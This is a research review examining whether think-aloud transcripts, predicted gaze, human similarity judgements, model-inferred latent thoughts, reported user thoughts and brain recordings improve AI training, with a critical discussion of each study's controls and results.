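Several cognitive models often fit the same choices, so transcripts might help researchers pick the right one. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. The researchers used GeCCo, in which a language model writes candidate cognitive models as computer code. They gave the language model either a person's choices alone or the choices with the transcript, then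 scored the cognitive models it wrote on ten choices it had not seen.

With transcripts, the models fitted those ten choices better on average, and better for 43 of the 72 people (59.7%). The best model also changed type for 69.4% of people, often from one that compares the two gambles directly to one that first combines each gamble's possible gains, losses and probabilities into an overall value. Xie and colleagues conclude that transcripts can identify mechanisms that behaviour alone cannot.

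That conclusion depends on how often the type changes when GeCCo runs twice on the same data, which Xie and colleagues don't report. A language model writes different code each time, and with so few choices, the data do little to narrow down the possibilities. If the system picked at random from three equally common types, 67% of people would change type between runs. The types were probably not equally common, which would lower this figure, but chance could still account for much of the 69.4%. Xie and colleagues ran the system ten times per person in each condition, so they could estimate the unreported rate by comparing runs within a condition.

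The better fit may also be overstated, because GeCCo used the ten test choices to decide which candidates to improve. And the transcripts might have helped just by giving the language model more ideas about how people evaluate gambles. To test this, researchers could give the model a transcript from another person who made similar choices. If that transcript worked equally well, the benefit would not come from information about the individual.

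### Human recordings and imitations of them

Neither of these studies trained an AI model on the transcripts, and nobody seems to have published work that trained a general-purpose model on human think-aloud recordings at scale. Mineault and colleagues write that descriptions of mental steps have already proved useful for fine-tuning AI, but they cite a paper on automated process supervision in mathematics by Luo and colleagues (2024), in which software labelled the steps of solutions written by a language model. That paper is evidence for training on intermediate steps, but not for training on what people say while they think.

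*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes a speech model trained on about 200,000 dialogues, or 5,000 hours of speech. Its developers apparently generated the think-aloud responses by prompting a language model rather than recording people solving problems. For comparison, Wurgaft and colleagues' recordings last about two minutes each, so they total roughly 170 hours, all on one arithmetic game.

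Developers would have little need to record people thinking aloud if language models could imitate them. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested whether a model could do this, using 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems. They told GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model produced a tidy multi-step solution to the whole problem.

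GPT-4.1's remarks were generally much longer than the students' and followed more smoothly from what came before. They became smoother still when it had more information about the problem. It also overestimated how often the students would be right. They got about 36% of steps right, but its average prediction was 69%, rising to 83% when it had more information.

The prompts were deliberately simple, and a newer model with better instructions might do better. Borchers and colleagues think faithful imitation will probably require fine-tuning on real think-aloud data. They suggest that models learn mostly from polished, expert-written solutions, which leave out hesitation and confusion. If they are right, generated transcripts will tend to lack the hesitation and confusion that make human recordings interesting as training data.

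A direct test would be to train one model on people's answers alone, a second on the answers and the human transcripts, and a third on the answers and transcripts written by a language model. If the generated transcripts worked as well as the human ones, there would be little reason to pay for recordings. The test should use a task such as planning or judging an argument, because a simple program can already supply correct steps for the Game of 24.

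### Eye movements predicted from text

Eye-trackers record where people look and for how long. A reader's eyes jump from word to word, sometimes go back, and tend to stay longer on difficult or unexpected words. Someone comparing two chatbot answers might reread a confusing sentence or skip the last paragraph, but a record of which answer they chose wouldn't show either.

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added information about gaze to a reward model. Their method has three steps:

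1. A separate network reads the prompt and the answer and predicts how people's eyes would move over them. It gives up to five numbers for each word fragment, such as the length of the first pause and the total reading time.
2. A small network converts these numbers into the format in which the reward model represents words.
3. The reward model receives the result along with the text, either placed in front of it or added to it fragment by fragment.

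The reward models take gaze only as an extra input and are still trained on which answer was preferred. The table shows how often each model scored the preferred answer higher, first without gaze features and then with the best-performing version of them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 65.5% → 71.5% | 65.9% → 70.2% | 66.3% → 71.0% |
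| HelpSteer2 | 53.3% → 62.4% | 54.7% → 62.3% | 54.1% → 58.7% |
| RewardBench | 50.9% → 58.5% | 46.9% → 58.4% | 41.2% → 60.5% |

Some of these gains start from a very low base. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report a 46.9% improvement for Mistral on RewardBench, relative to a model that did worse than guessing. HelpSteer2 has only 364 test pairs, so the scores without gaze features are hardly distinguishable from chance. The gains of four to six percentage points on OpenAssistant are more convincing, because those models had already learned something about preferences without gaze features.

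However, nobody tracked the raters' eyes. Networks predicted the gaze features from the same text that the reward model already receives, so the features cannot contain new information about the people who judged it. They could still make learning easier, because the networks were trained on recordings of people reading other texts, and the features may reflect which words readers generally find hard.

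But a much simpler signal might have the same effect. Long and rare words take longer to read, so predicted reading time may reflect little more than word length and frequency. In the main comparison, the baseline model gets nothing in place of the gaze features. A better baseline would get either the same features shuffled between words or the length and frequency of each word. Such a baseline is important because a constant sometimes helped as much as the privileged information in Provodin and colleagues' tests.

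Real recordings could add information because two people's eyes move differently over the same answer. To test this, researchers could check whether a rater's own eye movements predict their preference better than another rater's do. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest collecting eye movements from people reading chatbot answers. Most users have no eye-tracker, so the finished model would have to work without one. Other researchers have dealt with this by training the model to predict gaze as an extra task, though a model can learn to predict gaze without using it.

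### From odd-one-out choices to training targets

In an odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one least like the others. A single choice provides little information, but researchers can use millions of them to infer how similar people consider any two objects to be, which is a latent variable.

Vision models also represent similarity, by mapping each image to a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar images lie close together (Google DeepMind, 2025). But the placement can be odd. In one standard image classifier, lizards lie close to some plants and fruits because they share colours, textures or backgrounds.

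Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used human choices to correct this. They started with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people, covering 1,854 pictures of objects. To compare a vision model with people, they calculated the similarity S of each pair of images in the model's space and converted it into a probability:

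probability of pairing i with j = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

The remaining image, k, is the odd one out. Suppose a model gives a lizard and a fern a similarity of 2, the lizard and a dog 1, and the dog and the fern 0. It pairs the lizard with the fern 67% of the time, making the dog the odd one out. Most people would presumably pick the fern. As with the slot-machine estimates, choices do not determine the overall level of similarity, but this does not matter here because the method trains only on the probabilities.

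A single choice doesn't show how sure the person was, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the choices together to estimate how likely people were to pick each image in a set of three. They used these probabilities to adjust SigLIP, a large vision model trained on images and their captions. They learned a linear transformation of its representations that brought its probabilities closer to the human ones, without changing the network itself. This raised the share of human choices it matched from 44% to 62%. Because people disagree with each other, no model could exceed about 67%.

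The adjusted SigLIP then served as a teacher. It labelled ten million sets of three photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images. Each set contained two photographs from one cluster in the teacher's space and one from another. The researchers fine-tuned student vision models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving the students' weights far from their original values.

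The human choices probably taught the teacher little new about the objects. A linear transformation changes how much each feature counts but cannot make a network detect anything new. SigLIP must already have represented most of what it needed to agree with people, perhaps because of the captions, and the human data showed which of those features matter to people.

### How much the human judgements contributed

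The students improved at classifying images from a single labelled example per category in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that often fool vision models but not people. They also performed better when a test contained varieties missing from the training examples, such as other breeds of dog.

Copying a strong teacher might produce some of these gains even if the teacher had learned nothing from human choices. The 2024 version of the paper includes a control for this, in which Muttenthaler and colleagues left out the human adjustment and otherwise trained the students in the same way. The table shows how often the students agreed with the majority of people in a new experiment with 473 participants, on sets of three images from broadly different categories:

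| Student, and what it first learned from | Before | Teacher without human adjustment | Teacher with human adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled photographs) | 36% | 56% | 68% |
| SigLIP, small version (images and captions) | 47% | 52% | 68% |
| DINOv2 (images alone) | 57% | 49% | 69% |

The human choices made the students judge similarity more as people do. DINOv2 agreed with people less than before when it was trained without them. Every student trained with the human choices agreed with the majority more often than individual participants, who did so 62% of the time. This is possible because the majority view averages out individual quirks.

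The human adjustment contributed much less to the practical gains. When students learned a category from a single example, most of the improvement also appeared with the unadjusted teacher. The human adjustment gave better results in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage. The choice of images also mattered, as students trained on random sets of three images did substantially worse.

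The evidence is less direct for unfamiliar varieties. The teacher improved on these tests after training on its own labels, and some students outperformed it on one. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as a hint that the human judgements matter more here. Practice at telling clusters of images apart could also explain these results. The unadjusted teacher would be the right comparison.

Training the students directly on the 4.7 million human choices mostly made them worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example. They also matched human judgements less closely than students trained on the teacher's labels. The choices covered only 1,854 pictures, so the students overfitted, learning peculiarities of those pictures that did not apply to others. This is a rare case where a target inferred from behaviour worked better than the behaviour itself, although the two kinds of training also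 used different images and grouped them differently.

The students also appear to have learned something about human doubt. Before training, their uncertainty about sets from broadly different categories barely correlated with how long people took to choose (−0.01 to 0.18). Afterwards the correlations were about 0.5. The training did not use response times, so this is a fairly independent check on the inferred uncertainty. Students of the unadjusted teacher showed weaker correlations, which suggests that the human choices were partly responsible.

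The method treats the similarity of two images as fixed, but a third image can draw people's attention to a feature, such as colour, that they would otherwise ignore. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses this problem. The targets also average over people, although Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that similarity may vary between individuals and cultures and that some human judgements are flawed or contradictory. They tested their method only on images, but they suspect that language models have a similar weakness, because predicting the next word mainly teaches a model to tell likely words apart, not how those words relate to unlikely ones.

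## Training on thoughts inferred from written text

Recording people as they think is slow, while the web already holds trillions of words whose authors left no record of their thinking. Some researchers therefore use a language model to guess the missing thoughts, then train on the text with those guesses inserted. This could work because the guesses recover what the author was thinking, or because they are good teaching material whether or not they do. There is solid evidence that the inserted thoughts are useful for training, at least for mathematics, but very little evidence that they match what the author thought.

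### Filling in what the author left out

A web page about a statistical method might tell readers to shift their data so that its mean is zero, and add only that the method fails otherwise. The author may well have known why, but a model trained on the page sees the instruction without the reason. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat such a text, X, as the compressed result of unwritten thoughts, Z, and model the two together:

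p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z)

Here Z is a latent thought, written in ordinary prose, that stands for the missing reasoning. p(Z) is the probability of the thought before the text appears, and p(X | Z) is the probability of the text X given that thought.

To produce these thoughts, the researchers cut each document into chunks of about eight sentences. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each chunk along with the three before it, and prompted it for the background knowledge and reasoning behind the latest chunk. For the statistics page, GPT-4o-mini wrote that data with a nonzero mean would distort the measured variances and so lead the method to the wrong answer.

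A single model then learns two skills from these pairs. In a random half of them, the thought comes before its chunk of text, so the model practises producing a thought and using it to predict the text. In the other half, the thought comes after the chunk, so the model practises inferring thoughts from text. A marker indicates the order. The model learns both skills through ordinary next-word prediction, so standard training software needs hardly any changes.

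### How much the thoughts helped a small model

Ruan and colleagues tested this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using 480 million tokens (words or word fragments) of mathematical web pages. Each version trained on 8 billion tokens in total, so most versions went through their training data several times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems).

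| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Different pages throughout, with no repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases in four styles | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| The original pages with latent thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Training on latent thoughts worked better than training on human text drawn from a supply about 17 times as large. The paraphrases with added reasoning are the most informative comparison, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote them. They account for about 14 of the 20 points that latent thoughts gained on MATH, so most of that improvement came from having a capable model spell out the reasoning in some form.

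The researchers attribute the rest to keeping each thought separate from the text and next to the chunk it explains. To test this, they mixed the thoughts into the ordinary text beside unrelated chunks, and scores fell to 22.4% on MATH and 20.2% on GSM8K. But this control removed both the matching chunks and the markers around the thoughts. The model trained on properly paired thoughts scored only 20.3% on MATH and 23.0% on GSM8K when it had to reason in ordinary text during the test, so the change of format could explain all of the loss on MATH and most of it on GSM8K. A control that kept the markers but attached each thought to the wrong chunk would show whether the match matters.

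### A model that improves its own thoughts

A model trained on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts can only be as good as those thoughts allow. Ruan and colleagues therefore also had the model write its own, using expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for learning with hidden variables. It alternates between estimating the hidden variables with the current model and refitting the model to the estimates:

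1. The model first trains on a small set of pages with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini.
2. For each chunk of new text, it proposes several thoughts (usually four). The probability that it proposes a particular thought is q(Z | X).
3. Each proposal receives an importance weight, w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X).
4. The software keeps one proposal, chosen at random in proportion to the weights.
5. A fresh copy of the original model trains on the text with the thoughts that were kept, and the cycle repeats.

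The weight is higher for thoughts that have a high probability under the model before it sees the next chunk of text, and that make that chunk easier to predict. Dividing by q corrects for the model proposing some thoughts too often. A thought that copied out the next chunk would make that chunk certain, but it would get little weight because its probability beforehand would be very low.

Suppose a page has said that two consecutive square numbers differ by 35, and the next chunk gives the larger one as 324. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only two thoughts are possible:

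| | Solving 2n + 1 = 35 | Recalling what a square number is |
|---|---|---|
| p(Z) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| p(X \| Z) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| p(Z, X) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| q(Z \| X) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Weight w | 0.25 | 0.067 |

The chunk has a total probability of 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. By Bayes' rule, the model's own probabilities imply a 71% chance (0.10 / 0.14) that the equation lay behind the chunk, yet the model proposes the equation only 40% of the time. If it proposes each thought once, the weights give the equation a 79% chance of being kept (0.25 / (0.25 + 0.067)). Averaged over all possible proposals, the chance of keeping the equation is 40% with one proposal and 63% with four, and it approaches 71% as the number of proposals grows. Retraining on the kept thoughts therefore moves the model's guesses towards what its other probabilities already imply.

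The quantity that the method tries to raise is a lower limit on the log probability of the text. With K proposals, it is

log p(X) ≥ average of log[(w₁ + … + w_K) / K]

In the example, log p(X) is −1.97. The right-hand side is −2.18 with one proposal and −2.02 with four, so extra proposals bring the limit closer to the true value.

This calculation does not include the author's actual thoughts. A model that gave the chunk a 14% chance after either thought would fit the text equally well, even though its thoughts would have no effect on what it wrote. Text alone is not enough to identify the thoughts behind it, for the same reason that choices alone were not enough to identify the worth of two slot machines.

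The loop improved the model. After the warm-up on 240 million tokens, Ruan and colleagues ran it on 1.92 billion tokens of fixed text. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when they fine-tuned the model on similar problems before testing. These models beat others that received the same amount of training on the plain pages. Drawing more proposals also helped, up to the eight they tried. Some later thoughts corrected mistakes in earlier ones. In another experiment, which used new text in each round, updating the thought-writer between rounds worked better than keeping an old one.

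GPT-4o-mini supplied only the warm-up data, so the later gains are good evidence that a model can learn more from a text by working through it. The gains cannot come from new information about the author, because the model inferred the new thoughts from text it already had. One side effect was that GSM8K scores declined from round to round, though they stayed above those of models trained on plain pages, and fine-tuning removed the decline. The researchers suspect that training on so much mathematical text made the model worse at ordinary language.

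### Thoughts from a reader instead of the author

In *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to simulate an expert analysing a document, rather than to infer the author's thoughts. They put the simulated expert's thoughts after the document. A language model reads from left to right, so these thoughts can't help it predict the document.

The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one with inferred thoughts added to the text and one without. Adding thoughts raised accuracy from 9.1% to 21.8% on MATH and from 19.2% to 50.1% on GSM8K, even though the model with thoughts was trained on only about a third as many documents. That model averaged 43.9% over five tests, close to the 46.8% of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on 150 times as many tokens.

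That last comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the thoughts came from Qwen3-8B, a finished model that had already been trained on a vast amount of text and trained to reason. The experiments also compare the thoughts with plain documents and not with paraphrases, which accounted for much of the improvement in Ruan and colleagues' tests. The method also changes the mix of training material. Documents that need advanced reasoning received about 50% more thought text than those that need none, and mathematics and physics received the most. Wang and colleagues count this as a benefit, since hard material gets more training, but repeating hard documents more often might achieve some of the same effect.

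Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, went on to reward thoughts for being useful. They first had gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, insert thoughts into web text, and trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the result. They then used reinforcement learning, in which Llama read the start of a passage, wrote a thought, and continued the passage. The reward from gpt-oss-120b was 1 if the continuation matched the real one well enough and 0 otherwise. Finally, they trained every version of the model with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

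| Training of Llama 3 8B before the mathematics problems | Average score on five reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Plain text | 16% |
| Text with thoughts | 35% |
| Text with thoughts, then rewards for useful thoughts | 38% |

The results for Qwen3-8B, a stronger starting model, were very different. Before any training on mathematics problems, its scores on the same five tests averaged 59%. Training on plain text lowered the average to 47%, and text with thoughts lowered it to 43%. Adding the rewards brought it back to just under 60%. (These averages are calculated from the individual test scores. The averages printed in the paper are lower and don't match those scores, but they put the four results in the same order.) Imitating another model's thoughts evidently helps a model that reasons badly but can harm one that already reasons well.

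### The stronger model behind the thoughts

In all these experiments except the later rounds of Ruan and colleagues' loop, a more capable model wrote the thoughts used to train a less capable one. The gains may therefore come from distillation, in which the less capable model picks up the knowledge and habits of the more capable one. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, consider this worry more pressing for latent thoughts than for paraphrases.

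They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of general web text, with additions by Llama 3.1 8B. To measure the benefit, they estimated how much more web text an ordinary model would need to predict unseen web pages equally well. With 32 additions per document, the results were:

| Addition to each document | Equivalent amount of original text |
|---|---|
| Separate paraphrases | 1.48 times |
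| The same kind of paraphrases joined into one long document | 1.64 times |
| Thoughts inserted through the document | 1.80 times |

This extends the evidence beyond mathematics, and it measures how well the model predicts real human text instead of how well it scores on exams. The joined paraphrases are a valuable control because they contain no inferred thoughts, yet training on them gave half the improvement over separate paraphrases that training on thoughts gave. Kim and colleagues found that the model could train for about five times as many steps on long documents before it began to overfit. With the training settings that suited separate paraphrases, thoughts still did better, but adding more of them no longer increased their advantage.

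The researchers offer several reasons to think that distillation doesn't fully explain the gains. A student model five times as large gained more from the same additions, although it was closer in ability to Llama. Other studies, including Ruan and colleagues', report that models improve when trained on their own output. In computer vision, simple alterations such as blurring a picture help models of almost every size without involving a stronger model.

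The result with the larger student is weaker than it looks. That student had also seen only 200 million tokens, while Llama 3.1 8B had seen 15 trillion, so it still had plenty to copy from Llama, and a larger network can copy more. Wang and colleagues found that thoughts from a generator with 1.5 billion parameters taught a student more than thoughts from one with 7 billion on six of eight tests. This seems to be evidence against copying, but both generators had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so the smaller one's thoughts may just have contained the same lessons in a form that was easier to follow. A decisive experiment would use a generator trained only on the student's own text. Kim and colleagues judged that impractical because such a generator would need a large amount of text before it could write useful thoughts.

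### Useful text that is false

None of these controls tests whether the writer had the inferred thoughts. Ruan and colleagues call GPT-4o-mini's output "a proxy for human ground-truth thoughts", but they judge it by how well the trained models solve problems and predict text, and thoughts that nobody had can still improve both.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on problems together with the steps of a formal solver. These models did much better than models trained on solutions alone. Models trained on steps unrelated to their problems did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The setting was artificial, and irrelevant text might not work so well in web documents. Still, a higher test score after training on thoughts is poor evidence that the thoughts were right.

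A correct answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning written above it is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined models that write out solutions to school mathematics problems in a form that lets software check every step. It reports that 0.5% of correct answers to problems with 15 operations came with invalid reasoning. At 23 operations the share was 31.6%, and doubling the amount of training made no difference.

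GPT-4o-mini's thoughts are also unlikely to resemble an author's because its prompt calls for concise, declarative language in which every word is informative. People's thoughts include hesitation and wrong turns, which the dark-matter proposal is meant to capture and which GPT-4.1 left out when it imitated students thinking aloud. The statistics page is an informal tutorial whose author tells readers to look for the largest sum of squares. The thought inserted before that advice discusses eigenvectors and the Rayleigh quotient. The mathematics is sound and the thought is probably good training material, but the author may have been thinking only about how to keep the explanation simple.

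### Labelling searchers' states of mind

Some researchers check inferred mental states against human judgement. In *Beyond the Click*, Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026) labelled records of people using AOL's search engine in 2006, the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the film-rating site MovieLens. They wanted data for building simulated users that get confused or give up as real ones do. Their six labels come from information foraging theory, which compares a person looking for information to an animal looking for food. For example, "poor scent" means the current results look unhelpful, and "leaving patch" means the person abandons a line of search.

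Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed a label for each action, and GPT-4o challenged the proposal and then made the final decision. The two language models labelled about 533,000 actions in 51,000 sessions. To check the labels, three doctoral students independently labelled 500 sessions. The students agreed well with each other (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the models' labels matched theirs 92.4% of the time.

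That figure is probably too high, because the researchers adjusted the prompts until the system reached it on those same 500 sessions, a few of which also served as examples in the prompts. New sessions would give a fairer figure. The students were also outsiders reading the same logs, so their agreement shows that the system interprets behaviour as trained observers do, but it doesn't establish what the searchers were thinking. A searcher who clicked on nothing may have been frustrated or may have found the answer in the list of results. Zerhoudi and Granitzer say that the labels are inferences and not measurements.

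They also tested whether the labels help to predict behaviour, such as whether someone will continue a session. They compared networks of the same kind given the real labels, no labels, or labels shuffled at random within each session. On MovieLens, the real labels improved accuracy by an average of 7.7% over no labels, but by only 0.4% over shuffled ones. On the other two services, shuffled labels did slightly better on average than real ones. The researchers point out that without the shuffled labels, they would have credited mental states with gains that came from adding almost any extra input.

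However, shuffling labels within a session may be too strict a control, because it changes only their order, and a session full of "poor scent" labels could be informative in any order. Other features of the experiment make the labels look better than they are. Claude saw the whole session before labelling it, so a label on an early action could reflect what the person did later. On MovieLens, a high rating counts as success and a low one as poor scent, but the list of actions given to the comparison network did not distinguish high ratings from low. Some of the benefit there may therefore come from the rating information in the labels.

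### Asking people what they thought

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to training a general-purpose model on inferred states. It trained Qwen3-8B to predict how particular people would reply to news stories, personal dilemmas and other texts. The model describes the person's belief, goal, emotion, value, stance or communication style, and a second language model rewards descriptions that are consistent with the person's real reply. Qwen3-8B is also rewarded for the reply it writes.

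Another language model scored how well the predicted replies matched the real ones, out of 100. The untrained model averaged 9.5, and training it to imitate real replies lowered the score to 6.5. Adding thoughts that GPT-5-mini had inferred from those replies raised it to 8.6. Rewarding good replies alone gave at most 10.4, and rewarding inferred states as well gave 13.2. Rewarding inferred states therefore seems to help beyond rewarding replies alone, though all the scores are low. In addition, 111 people wrote a reply and then rated the models' versions. Of these, 56% found the reply from the model rewarded for both mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45% for the best alternative. They did not rate the inferred states, though only they could have said whether those were right.

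*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked people to report their thoughts while they used chatbots for tasks of their own choosing. The 1,058 participants privately noted why they sent a message or how they reacted to an answer, which produced 10,174 reported thoughts. One inexperienced traveller was anxious about going abroad, but asked what sounded like a routine question about preparing for a trip. The chatbot replied with a standard checklist. The traveller found it too generic, but asked for a more structured breakdown without mentioning any dissatisfaction.

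Three leading models tried to infer such thoughts from the conversations. On a similarity scale from 1 to 5, their guesses scored about 2.9 for reasons and 2.5 for reactions. Often several different thoughts fitted the same messages. How bad these scores are depends on how well another person would have done, and the thoughts behind a mathematical derivation may be easier to reconstruct than a traveller's anxiety. But this is the most direct evidence so far of how accurate inferred thoughts are, and it suggests that they are often only loosely related to what people say they were thinking.

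The reported thoughts also contained information that the conversations lacked. Giving them to a model improved its predictions of what users would do next by 41.7% relative to its predictions without them. The reported thoughts are an imperfect standard because people can be wrong about their own reasons, and having to explain each message may change what they write. Even so, they come from outside the text, unlike any latent thought written by a language model.

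*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) uses simulated users, whose mental states are correct by construction, as the flight customers' preferences were in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. A simulator gives each user a changing mental state, an "oracle" assistant that can see the state writes helpful answers, and a model learns from those answers without seeing the state. The method may share a weakness with Qiu and colleagues' experiment, in which models learned less from an oracle's answers than from good guesses.

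Researchers could use Jin and colleagues' data to test whether inferred thoughts need to be accurate. They could train one assistant on the thoughts people reported, another on a language model's guesses about the same messages, and a third on reported thoughts attached to the wrong messages. If the guesses worked as well as the reports, developers would not need to know what users really thought, at least for that purpose. About 10,000 thoughts would be enough to fine-tune a model this way, but far too few for the pre-training experiments, where the inserted thoughts totalled more than a billion tokens.

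## Training on brain recordings

Brain recordings could capture mental states that people neither act on nor report. Researchers have fine-tuned speech models to predict such recordings, a method they call brain-tuning. The models became better at predicting new people's brain activity. They also improved on some other tasks, but where they improved most, features from an ordinary language model worked about as well. Nobody seems to have published work that trains a large general-purpose model on recordings of people planning, doubting or changing their minds, which are the recordings the dark-matter proposal needs.

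### What the instruments measure

No instrument records thoughts, or even the full activity of the brain's neurons. Each of these methods picks up a different trace of that activity:

| Method | What it measures | Strengths | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow neural activity | Covers the whole brain in fine detail | Slow and expensive, and the person has to lie still in a scanner |
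| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity, through electrodes on the scalp | Very fast, cheap and wearable | Gives only a rough idea of where the activity is |
| Electrocorticography (ECoG) | Electrical activity, through electrodes on the surface of the brain | Precise in both time and place | Requires surgery and covers only part of the brain |

Most brain-tuning studies use fMRI. After a burst of neural activity, the fMRI signal takes three to four seconds to peak and another four to six to fade (Vaidya, Antonello and Huth, 2026, *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*). The scanner typically takes an image every two seconds, and each image is made up of tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. A single image taken while someone listens to a story therefore reflects their response to perhaps twenty words, so a moment of doubt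 about one word blends with the responses to the words around it.

ECoG avoids this blurring, but surgeons implant the electrodes only in patients who need them for treatment. Surgeons place the electrodes where the patient's condition requires and usually remove them within days.

### How brain-tuning works

The basic procedure comes from Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*. They used recordings of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. They fine-tuned three small speech models, each with about 90 million parameters: Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of OpenAI's Whisper that processes sound. Training had four steps:

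1. The model receives a 16-second stretch of a story and converts it into internal features.
2. An added layer turns the average of these features into a predicted response for each voxel.
3. The software compares the prediction with the recorded response and squares the differences.
4. Training adjusts the added layer and most of the speech model to reduce this error.

The fourth step, which changes the model, separates brain-tuning from ordinary neuroscience, where researchers have long predicted brain activity from the features of a model they leave unchanged.

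To measure the effect, the researchers fitted a new linear formula that predicts brain activity from the finished model's features. They tested it on a story they had kept out of training and calculated the correlation between predicted and real activity. Because some voxels are much noisier than others, they divided each voxel's correlation by an estimate of how predictable that voxel is. The result is called brain alignment.

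Brain-tuning raised Wav2vec 2.0's and HuBERT's alignment with brain activity by about 30% in regions that process the meaning of language. Whisper's alignment did not improve significantly in those regions, and none of the models improved significantly in the regions that first process sound.

### Better predictions of brains

These gains carry over to other people. In *BrainWavLM*, Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tuned a similar speech model separately on each of three listeners, using 18 to 20 hours of recordings per person. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity in the same listener rose by 12.5% on average. A model tuned on one listener also improved predictions for each of the others by at least 7%, so it must have learned something their brains have in common.

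In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained a single model on recordings from three people, which they first mapped onto a common template because brains differ in size and shape. Alignment rose by up to 50%. For people not included in training, the model needed about a fifth of the usual recordings to match the original model's best predictions. Models tuned on one person needed about twice that amount. The jointly trained model also improved predictions for 16 people in a separate dataset who had listened to a different story.

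Vaidya and colleagues tuned a speech model on fMRI, then used its features to predict a different kind of brain recording, ECoG, from nine patients who had listened to a 30-minute podcast. Prediction error fell by 1.16% for slow changes in the electrical signal and by 0.6% for changes too fast for fMRI to detect. Halving the number of fMRI images per second made almost no difference.

The ECoG improvement is tiny, but it is a good check on the method. A model that had learned only the quirks of an fMRI scanner, or of three particular people, should not get better at predicting electrical activity in nine others. Brain-tuning evidently teaches models something real about how brains respond to speech. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether that makes the models any better at the tasks people use them for.

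### What remains of the gain on other tasks

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva tested their models on several tasks that involve no brain data. The models had to identify the speech sounds in a clip, recognise single words, work out what action a spoken request called for, and tell apart three types of test sentence. Two of the models also had to transcribe speech. Brain-tuning improved performance on all these tasks, but it did not consistently improve emotion recognition.

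To find out why, the researchers trained copies of Wav2vec 2.0 on the same stories with different targets:

| Training target | Performance on the other tasks |
|---|---|
| Recorded brain responses | Better than the original model on most tasks |
| Brain responses shuffled so that they no longer match the audio | Worse than the original model |
| The model's usual training task | About the same as the original model |
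| Features of a larger speech model | Little or no better than the original model |
| Features of the language model Llama 2 | Better on two tasks, and slightly better than brain-tuning on both |

Training on the stories alone did not help, and training on shuffled recordings made performance worse, so the real recordings must contain useful information. But Llama 2's features did better than brain-tuning at identifying speech sounds and sentence types, the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most. Brain-tuning did better only on tasks where its effect was smaller.

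Text models help on the same tasks as brain-tuning. Because text models contain rich information about meaning, Moussa and colleagues take this overlap as evidence that brain-tuning improves how a model represents meaning. That is plausible, although identifying speech sounds is an odd test of meaning. The overlap also suggests that developers can get most of the benefit of brain recordings from a free language model.

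Later studies support this. In the multi-person experiment, as the researchers added recordings, the brain-tuned model caught up on the same two tasks with a model tuned on Llama 2's features. In BrainWavLM, tuning on features that a larger Llama model had computed from the transcripts improved brain prediction by 11.1%, almost nine-tenths of the gain from real recordings. Word meanings were equally easy to read from the two models' final features. The model tuned on real recordings predicted brain activity slightly better, which matters to neuroscientists but is not much use to anyone else.

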